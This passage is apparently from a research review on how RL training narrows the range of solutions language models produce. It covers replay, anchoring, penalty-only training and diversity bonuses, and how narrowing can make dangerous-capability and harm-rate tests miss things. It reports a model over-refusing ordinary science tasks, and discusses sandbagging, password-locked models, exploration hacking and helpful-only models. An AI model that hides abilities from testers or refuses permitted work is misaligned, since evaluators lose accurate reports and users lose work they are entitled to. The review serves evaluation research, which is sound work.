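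The researchers also compared the model's strategies with published human solutions to 20 AIME problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model covered more human strategies than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known approaches, while the starting model found two. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and did not include an ordinary GRPO model for comparison.

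The judges were much larger than the models being trained. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 72-billion-parameter judge, and the others had 32-billion-parameter judges. A model might also learn to make its solutions look different to the judge. The human comparison offers some protection against that, but the pass@k scores don't.

### Replaying one example of each solution

Both rarity methods depend on current rollouts, so they can't reward a solution that has stopped appearing. Replay instead stores the solution while the model can still produce it.

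d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct response in each solution mode for each training problem. Later responses in the same mode do not change the store. At regular intervals, training also raises the average log-probability of the stored responses:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} \frac{\log \pi(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

Here *M* is the number of stored modes, *e_c* is the example for mode *c*, and |*e_c*| is its length in tokens. Adding the method to MaxRL gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr.

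In the softmax model, replay protects rare modes because it raises a stored mode's score fastest when the mode is close to disappearing. Ignoring length, the score changes at the rate 1/*M* − *p*, where *M* is the number of stored modes and *p* is the mode's probability. With two stored modes, the rate for one at probability 0.001 is 0.499. Ordinary RL scales its update by *p*, so the rate for the same mode would be less than 0.001.

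On ModeBench's puzzles, Re:Max raised the average pass@8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 90% compared with Dr. GRPO, and the model's effective number of modes was 1.9 times as high. The gains over training without replay held on average across three model sizes and, for the smallest model, across three difficulty levels. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed modes in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of giving every mode equal weight, the model used about 0.6 fewer modes per graph-colouring problem.

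The researchers also tested whether the extra answers were useful. They took eight answers to a problem and then changed the task, for instance by removing an ingredient or a colour. In all five domains, sets from the replay-trained models were more likely to include an answer that was still valid.

A strong KL penalty was sometimes a simpler alternative to replay. On average, it lowered accuracy more than replay did for the same variety, but it did better in Python and PantryPlan, where the starting model already used many modes.

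Replay can keep only solutions that the model finds. Each problem got 128 rollouts in training, so a solution whose probability stayed at 0.1% would have only a 12% chance of appearing at least once.

### Searching before training starts

Moussa and colleagues search for solutions before RL can suppress any. Their *EliteReplay* adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that fills a grid with good solutions of different kinds. For database queries, it works as follows:

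1. The base model writes some queries, and a checker keeps the correct ones.
2. A second model uses these to draw up a list of possible approaches, including some that the base model has not tried.
3. The software picks an approach with no stored solution and asks the base model to use it, showing a correct query of another kind as a starting point.
4. If the new query is correct, it fills its cell in the grid, or replaces a longer query already there.

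They did this for 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions. During RL, replay of the stored queries made up 5% of the training objective.

The trained model kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies on BIRD, compared with 34–39% for the other RL methods. On AmbiQT's ambiguous questions, it covered both readings 27.0% of the time, nearly twice as often as the best of the other methods. The base model covered both 37.0% of the time.

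Three versions show what each part contributes on BIRD:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Different correct strategies in 128 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *EliteReplay* | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary base-model samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the grid's solutions, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Replaying ordinary samples was enough to preserve coverage, and the search mainly added strategies. Without continued replay, GRPO removed nearly all the benefit of the varied examples. Gurung and colleagues' programming models kept more of that benefit through RL, but that experiment measured solved problems rather than distinct strategies.

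Replay reduced accuracy here, since the version without it had the highest pass@1 by more than four points. All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters. *EliteReplay* also needs a search for each stored question. However, extra sampling alone does not explain the additional strategies, because the version that replays ordinary samples used the same generation budget.

### Shielding problems the base model rarely solves

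*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes Per-Problem Base Anchoring, a method that leaves some problems out of reward training. The frozen base model first attempts each problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, the problem gets ordinary GRPO updates. If none does, a KL penalty keeps the trained model's responses to that problem close to the base model's. This penalty replaced reward training for about 70% of the training problems.

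A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of failing all eight attempts. Eight attempts therefore usually cannot distinguish that problem from one the model never solves, so the method shields both.

The first three rows below show scores for Qwen2.5-7B on new Omni-MATH problems, with trained scores averaged over three runs. The controls are single runs on a separate set of 3,000 problems, where GRPO and anchoring scored similarly to the results shown.

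| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| Control: shield a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Control: drop the shielded problems entirely | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Control: stop GRPO after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |

Taken at face value, these results show that the choice of problems matters and that the KL penalty has a benefit beyond that of leaving problems out. But the figures need independent replication. The study reports that GRPO stopped solving an average of 201 problems, but it also reports 654 such problems among the rarely solved ones alone, which should be a subset of the 201. The first GRPO run trained for 1,000 steps, yet its pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks are exactly the same as those of Yue and colleagues' model after 150 steps. In Yue and colleagues'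 longer run, coverage had fallen well below that level by step 450.

Bayesian Boundary Gating does nearly the opposite of anchoring, giving most of its training weight to problems with no successes in eight rollouts. The two methods also treat wrong responses differently, which may explain how both could work. Anchoring neither rewards nor penalises them, while Bayesian Boundary Gating penalises them and so shifts probability to other answers.

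### Learning only from wrong answers

Some researchers go further and drop the reward for correct answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that only penalising wrong responses raised pass@k above the base model's for *k* up to 256. Rewarding only correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large *k*. Jin and colleagues' run without positive advantages also had a higher pass@64 than GRPO, but a lower pass@1.

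The usual explanation is that a penalty spreads probability over everything else the model might have said, including rare solutions, whereas a reward concentrates it on one response. That is true of a single update but not of the average. Take the earlier example, with a common solution at 0.09, a rare one at 0.01 and a wrong answer at 0.90. For a learning rate η, each update changes the logarithm of the ratio between common and rare as follows:

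| Sampled response | Reward correct answers only | Penalise wrong answers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common solution (9%) | +0.92η | 0 |
| Rare solution (1%) | −1.08η | 0 |
| Wrong answer (90%) | 0 | +0.08η |
| **Average** | **+0.072η** | **+0.072η** |

The averages match because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. In this simple model, penalties favour the common solution just as much in the long run, but they do so in small, steady steps, without the large random jumps that can wipe out a rare solution when it happens to be missing from several groups. The advantage in real training must come from this lower randomness or from factors the simple model leaves out, such as clipping, the optimiser and interference between problems.

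### Choosing what should vary in an agent's actions

Developers of agents that act over many steps may care about one kind of variety more than another. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the developer choose which kind to reward through a short function that turns each rollout into a few numbers, such as how often the agent visited each location. Their method, Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO), measures how far each rollout's numbers are from those of the others in its group and adds a bonus to the rollout's advantage for that distance.

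The bonus has to differ between rollouts, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels any amount added to the whole group. Failed rollouts also receive the bonus, so an unusual failure gets a higher reward than an ordinary one. This encourages exploration, but it can also teach the agent to act unusually for no purpose.

In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained without the bonus succeeded 91.6% of the time. With a moderate bonus, the success rate ranged from 86.8% to 91.6%, depending on what the developer varied and how the method measured distance. When asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent trained without the bonus took the same route in seven of eight attempts. The agent trained for varied locations used three successful routes.

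Fu and colleagues then tested both agents, without more training, on tasks known to have alternative solutions:

| Condition | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| User forbids certain locations | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Needed locations become unavailable | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The second agent did slightly worse when nothing went wrong and clearly better when its usual route was blocked. The test uses tasks selected because variety can help on them, so the benefit would be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

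### Requirements and costs

These results are not enough to rank the methods, because the experiments differ in model, task, length of training, number of attempts and definition of a solution. A method's gain can also look larger when the baseline it is compared with has lost more rare solutions.

| Method | What it needs beyond ordinary RL | Effect on one-attempt accuracy | Largest model tested |
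| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@k objective (Walder and Karkhanis) | A different reward formula | 2–4 points lower on mathematics and code at *k* = 8; no loss if *k* later returns to 1 | 9B |
| Rarity reward (He and colleagues) | A ranking of rollouts by probability | Slightly lower | 7B |
| Strategy weighting (Hu and colleagues) | A larger model as judge | No loss reported | 8B |
| Re:Max (d'Aliberti and colleagues) | A program that identifies modes; extra updates | Main results are for pass@8, which rose | 3B |
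| *EliteReplay* (Moussa and colleagues) | A search before RL; a labelling model; extra updates | Within the range of other RL methods | 4B |
| Anchoring (*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*) | Eight base-model attempts per problem, repeated at intervals | 3.9 points higher | 7B |
| Penalties only (Jin and colleagues) | Nothing | 2.3 points lower | 7B |
| TJPO (Fu and colleagues) | A hand-written description of what should vary | 0–5 points lower | 7B |

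Comparisons within one experiment are more informative, and they suggest that methods often lose their advantage on a new task. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested several alternatives to replay on the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. GAPO nearly tripled the effective number of modes in PantryPlan, but none of the alternatives improved both accuracy and variety consistently across the five domains. In another comparison, on database queries, two methods designed to preserve variety, SetPO and DPH-F, reached a pass@128 of 68–69%, about the same as plain GRPO and below the base model's 73.6%. Both comparisons come from developers of replay methods and use tasks where a program can tell one solution from another. For written mathematics, where no such program exists, nobody has compared replay with a judge-based reward on the same model.

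## Can narrowing make a capability test miss what a model can do?

Narrowing can probably make a capability test miss what a model can do, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles. In the closest direct test on a dangerous ability, hacking, training reduced performance at larger numbers of attempts, but the training was supervised rather than RL.

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards the models need and whether to release them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out abilities at its highest level of cybersecurity risk in Astra, a model then unreleased. By September it had concluded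 that Astra did reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the finding required stronger safeguards during development and before release. If testing had missed the ability, Astra could have been left with weaker safeguards.

### What a failed test shows

If a model succeeds in a test, it can do the task. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because better prompts, better tools or further training might have produced a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory bugs. When other researchers later gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), it exploited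 71% of the bugs in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

Even the limit on response length can change which of two models scores higher. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared base models with fine-tuned versions on GSM8K. With a limit of 192 tokens, the base model Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.0% and its fine-tuned version 14.0%. With 768 tokens, the base model scored 24.0% and the fine-tuned version 14.5%. At the shorter limit, the base model had been running out of tokens before reaching an answer.

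### How many attempts do testers allow?

A model's success on one attempt can differ greatly from its success within a given number of attempts, and both can differ from its success after further prompting or training. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking tasks, the model's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once.

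Whether pass@1 or pass@k matters more depends on the attack. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a login page that locks an account after several failures with a program that attackers can study on their own computers. An attacker facing the login page needs a model that succeeds almost at once, so pass@1 is the better measure. An attacker studying the program can keep trying and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so pass@k is more relevant.

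The table shows attempt counts that Wei and colleagues collected from earlier tests, plus two from the Astra system card. The last two columns give the chance that every attempt at a task fails, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Test | Attempts per task | Every attempt fails at a 10% success rate | Every attempt fails at a 1% success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 3 | 73% | 97% |
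| OpenAI, Astra on SRE-Bench | 4 | 66% | 96% |
| OpenAI, Astra on ExploitBench | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| UK and US AI safety institutes, o1 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 28% | 89% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 4% | 74% |

All of these tests would usually miss a solution with a 1% success rate on any one task. A whole benchmark is less likely to miss such an ability. If a model had a 1% success rate on each of 40 tasks, it would solve four or five of them on average with 12 attempts at each, and the chance of no successes would be below 1%. A miss is more likely when an ability shows up on only one or two of the tasks.

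Wei and colleagues advise testers to raise the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. This may not be enough for a narrowed model. If the model keeps repeating one approach, its score stops rising early, even if it could complete another approach when started on it, as the late Countdown model could. A score that has stopped rising is good evidence that more of the same sampling will not help, but weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

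Wei and colleagues found that a model solved more puzzles when it rewrote its prompt after each failure than when it tried again with the same prompt. With less than $36 of computing, they raised its success on one set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% over a single-attempt baseline of 0.58.

### Testing only an earlier model can understate the danger

RL usually raises success on one attempt, so testing only the base model would often underestimate the performance users will get. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), RL raised the pass@8 of Llama-3.1-8B on easy cryptography puzzles by 0.80, so the model can have solved at most a fifth of them within eight attempts before training. After training, it did better than GPT-4.1, a much stronger general model. Eight attempts are too few to show whether it also lost rare solutions.

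However, later versions are not always better at a given task. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared models from the same families on interactive hacking puzzles before and after post-training aimed at coding. The effect ranged from a substantial loss to a clear gain, depending on whether the training data taught the security reasoning the puzzles required. These comparisons cover whole post-training recipes, so they do not isolate the effect of RL or narrowing, but they are a good reason to test more than one version.

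### Could an earlier version pass where the final one fails?

Wei and colleagues' self-training experiment comes closest to testing this directly. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct 54 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, collected its 33 successful attempts and trained it to imitate them. After five passes through this data, it outperformed the starting model on 36 new puzzles at different numbers of attempts. After ten passes, its pass@1 on the original puzzles was higher, but its pass@k at larger *k* was lower on both sets. Wei and colleagues attribute this to less varied outputs.

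The experiment is small, with only 12 attempts per puzzle, and the model learned by imitating its own successes. It shows that training can improve a model's performance on hacking puzzles when it gets one attempt, while reducing the number of puzzles it solves when it gets more. The claim that RL would do the same to a dangerous ability is an inference from the mathematics and from puzzle experiments, where base models or earlier checkpoints often solved problems that the later model missed.

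A hypothetical example shows how narrowing could affect a test. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on each of two tasks before RL. RL raises the rate to 60% on task A but lowers it to 0.1% on task B. A tester can make at most 30 attempts per task.

| How the tester uses the 30 attempts | Chance of solving task A | Chance of solving task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on the model before RL | 79% | 79% |
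| All on the model after RL | more than 99.9% | 3% |
| 15 on each | more than 99.9% | 54% |

Splitting the attempts barely lowers the chance of success on task A and makes a success on task B far more likely. The example makes the earlier model look better than it should, though, because a true base model may be unable to use tools or follow the required format. A checkpoint from early in RL, when solution coverage peaked in Countdown, may therefore be a better choice. Testers who know which solution to try can also give the model the start of it.

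Whether a loss like the one on task B matters depends on who could reverse it. People who can only use the released model would rarely get the solution either, but someone who can fine-tune the model or steal an earlier checkpoint isn't limited in this way. Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish misuse from the risk that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that human testers had failed to bring out.

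### Password-locked models

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether the method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

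Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Fine-tuning worked less well for getting models to explain mistakes in code, and examples from a weaker model often left much of the ability hidden, however many were used.

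Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL without examples, rewarding correct answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and then trained on 64 of its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but only if the locked model was already right often enough. On mathematics, RL did worse when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it failed to find good solutions.

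The weak results on mathematics are the most relevant to narrowing. Once a rare solution has stopped appearing in rollouts, RL has nothing to reinforce, so more RL may be a poor way to find out whether the model can still use it. An earlier checkpoint might still produce the solution, in which case testers could fine-tune the later model on a few of that checkpoint's correct answers. The password experiments suggest that a few could be enough. But success would not show whether fine-tuning had brought back an ability or taught it again, whereas researchers know that a password-locked model already had the ability.

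Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained the hidden ability, which may have made it easier to recover than one that ordinary training has made rare. Unlocking took two to four times as much data when they locked small models from the start of training instead of by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also recovered hidden abilities through training, but cautions that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform for other reasons.

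Supplying the start of a response takes less work. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this method recovered part of a password-locked ability without any examples or training. That fits the Countdown results, where a supplied opening also recovered only some solutions.

RL could also fail as a test if a model limited its own exploration during training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) investigates this possibility.

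### Training a model to find its worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used RL for elicitation before it released the weights of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing could make it. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, producing what developers call a helpful-only model. They also trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

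The biology version improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser. The released model had scored zero on one test only because it refused to answer. Hacking performance barely improved, and the gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Having the model imitate a stronger model's successes or choose the best of several next steps added at most four percentage points.

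Repeated attempts raised the model's success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-funded attacker searching public code could feasibly make that many attempts, but that the number would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

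This is fairly good evidence that a modest amount of extra RL would not have turned gpt-oss into a much better hacker. It is weaker evidence about solutions that earlier training had made rare, because the extra RL started from a near-final checkpoint that had already been through extensive RL. Giving an earlier checkpoint the same training would be a better way to look for such solutions.

### Which versions do developers test?

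Developers acknowledge in their policies that elicitation matters, but they differ in what they ask for. OpenAI noted in an early version of its framework that fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company's 2025 revision for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. For Astra, OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding, and it describes the results as a lower bound that fine-tuning or longer rollouts might exceed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework that includes fine-tuning and calls for as much elicitation effort as a likely attacker could manage. The reviewers scored that part at 75% and asked for specifics, such as how much computing power the developer would use for fine-tuning.

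Refusals are a separate problem, since a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly tested versions with them. Testing with safeguards can seriously distort a result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one outside test of long tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed them to an older model.

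Some recent tests avoid this problem. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. In some of its biology tests, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. On one of them, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% expert baseline.

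In other biology tests, OpenAI ran a helpful-only version alongside Astra. Astra was better at predicting the effects of protein mutations (0.40 against 0.35), while the helpful-only version was better at predicting which cells a virus could enter (0.45 against 0.42). These differences are small and may be noise. Still, taking the best result from several versions, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is a sensible precaution in case one version has lost a capability.

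But a model without refusals may still have been through RL. Bowen and colleagues point out that a version from before the safeguards may not exist, because developers can train a model to refuse and to do other things at the same time. They may then have to make a helpful-only version, as Wallace and colleagues did by adding more RL to a nearly finished model. Such a version has been through the same reasoning training as the released model, so it has probably lost many of the same rare solutions. To find those, a developer would need to test a checkpoint from before RL or early in it, with the same tools and enough tokens to finish.

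## How does narrowing affect the search for rare harmful behaviour?

A developer can still measure how often a deployed model misbehaves after narrowing, because a random sample of responses gives an unbiased estimate of that rate, however repetitive the responses are. But narrowing can make a test that finds no misbehaviour weaker evidence of how the model would behave if its prompt, settings or training changed. It may also concentrate the risk in fewer prompts, which would make it more important to test many different ones.

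Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model can do something at all. In everyday use, how often a behaviour occurs also matters, because a popular model answers so many queries that even very rare failures will happen.

### How many samples does a test need?

Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in a million uses. A test of 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of including one, but 100 million uses would produce about 100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with this risk. The model would average one harmful output a day, although about 37% of days would have none.

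If a test of *n* independent responses finds nothing harmful, the same 95% upper bound applies as for problems a model never solves. It is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Responses, none harmful | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful responses in 100 million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
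| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The bound also assumes that the checker recognises every harmful response. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The chance that a test catches a harmful response depends on how often the model gives one, not on the model's entropy. Suppose two models each give a harmful response once in 1,000 uses, one always in the same words and the other in a hundred different ways. A test of a given size is equally likely to catch a harmful response from either model. It will find less varied examples from the first model, but users would also see less varied harm from that model.

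### The current rate and the rate after a change

The estimate applies to deployment only if the test uses the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools, sampling settings and mix of prompts.

A small difference in sampling settings can change the measured rate of a rare harmful response. Suppose the response depends on one token that has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, the token's probability is about 0.001%, so a test there would understate the rate at temperature 1 by a factor of about 100. A top-p filter could remove the token altogether.

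Narrowing matters more when the conditions change after the test. In Countdown, the model stopped choosing some openings that it could still complete. If a harmful behaviour works the same way, the model might start it once in a million responses and complete it half the time, so it would occur in one in two million responses. If a new system prompt made the model start it in 1% of responses, the overall rate would rise to one in 200, with no change to the weights. The original test would have measured the original rate correctly but would not have shown that it could rise this much.

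Further training can have a similar effect, as fine-tuning did on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. Both experiments tested what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so applying them to harmful behaviour is an inference. That inference is still a good reason to repeat safety tests whenever the prompt, settings or weights change.

### Why more samples cannot replace more prompts

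A tester who can sample 1,000 responses can draw them from a few prompts or from many. The best choice depends on how the risk is distributed across prompts. The table below compares two cases in which 1% of all responses are harmful. The risk is either spread out, so that each response has a 1% chance of being harmful whatever the prompt, or concentrated, so that one prompt in 100 always gets a harmful response and the others never do.

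| Test | Chance of finding a harmful response, risk spread out | Chance of finding a harmful response, risk concentrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 prompts, 100 responses each | more than 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

For *m* random prompts with *k* responses each, where prompt *i* has harm rate *p_i*, the variance of the estimated average rate is

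$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{mk}$$

More responses per prompt shrink only the second term. The first depends on how much prompts differ, and only more prompts can reduce it.

RL may push a model towards the concentrated case. If rates of harmful responses become polarised, as success rates did in Yue and colleagues' Minerva results, later samples from a prompt will mostly repeat the result of the first. The 3/*n* bound would then be far too optimistic for a test that counted 100 responses to each of ten prompts as 1,000 independent samples.

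Small differences in wording can change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues often found differences this large when they had another model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the target models' safeguards. For one query to Microsoft's model Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewording. A tester would need around a million samples of the original to expect one harmful answer, but only about five of the rewording. This is an extreme case, because it compares the original with the worst of 25 alternatives.

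### Ten thousand answers to the same query

Repeated sampling still reveals a lot of harmful behaviour that a single response does not. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful queries from the benchmark StrongREJECT, without wording designed to defeat their safeguards. They compared the single response each model gave when always choosing the most likely token with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

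| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one response | Queries with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 times |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 times |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 times |

The last percentage column measures problem coverage, counting harmful answers instead of correct ones, so two models' curves can cross, as they can with pass@k. With few samples per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B, but beyond 1,000 samples it gave them to more. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times someone is likely to ask. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report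 it.

With this many samples, the judge's mistakes also matter. If it wrongly flagged two in every 100,000 harmless responses, about 18% of queries would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 responses, enough to account for Olmo's entire score. The same error rate could not explain the much higher scores of the Llama and Qwen models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and add that a judge might miss harm from a capable misaligned model.

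The increase also overstates the effect of repetition alone, because the two columns differ in temperature as well as the number of responses. A query counts the same whether one response in 10,000 is harmful or half of them are. To estimate how often users will encounter harmful responses, a developer needs the probability of a harmful response to each query.

### A cheaper way to estimate small probabilities

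Sampling 10,000 responses for every query is expensive, and it still says little about probabilities much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They drew responses from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference. If *p*(*y_i*) is the probability of response *y_i* under the deployed model, *q*(*y_i*) is its probability under the modified one, and *h*(*y_i*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* responses is

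$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

For example, suppose the modified model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times less likely under the deployed model. Among 500 responses, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a harmful response. The estimated rate for the deployed model is therefore 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses directly from the deployed model would have only a 5% chance of finding even one harmful answer.

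The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

The method estimates how often the deployed model gives harmful answers to a given query, not how it would behave after a change, even though the modified version is often an example of such a change. If the deployed model has a kind of harmful response that the modified version almost never produces, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Also, 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

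Users need the method to predict risk for queries that nobody has tested. Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 reworded queries at random and used 30% to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. But both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 queries, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk of new queries.

### Forecasting risk at a larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the riskiest query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with a 1% elicitation probability will usually look safe in a single test, but it is far more dangerous than one with a probability of one in a billion. Measuring these probabilities is therefore informative even when every sampled response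 is harmless.

The forecast uses the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-b}$$

where *C* and *b* are constants fitted to those ten queries. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000. In 100,000, it would be about one in 2,400.

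The main experiment used requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that two Claude models and their base models would respond with one particular sentence. They used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

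Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but some were wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the riskiest, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and 72% of its forecasts too low.

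Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, but it misses responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each one for a key term. Their forecasts of whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with varying system prompts. Its average error on these questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

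A deployment can be risky even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful response, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore also use 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of any harmful response in a whole deployment, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. People who adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses would break that assumption. The fitted curve also applies to only one set of weights, so a forecast made before RL can't be relied on afterwards.

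### Does RLVR make harmful responses rarer?

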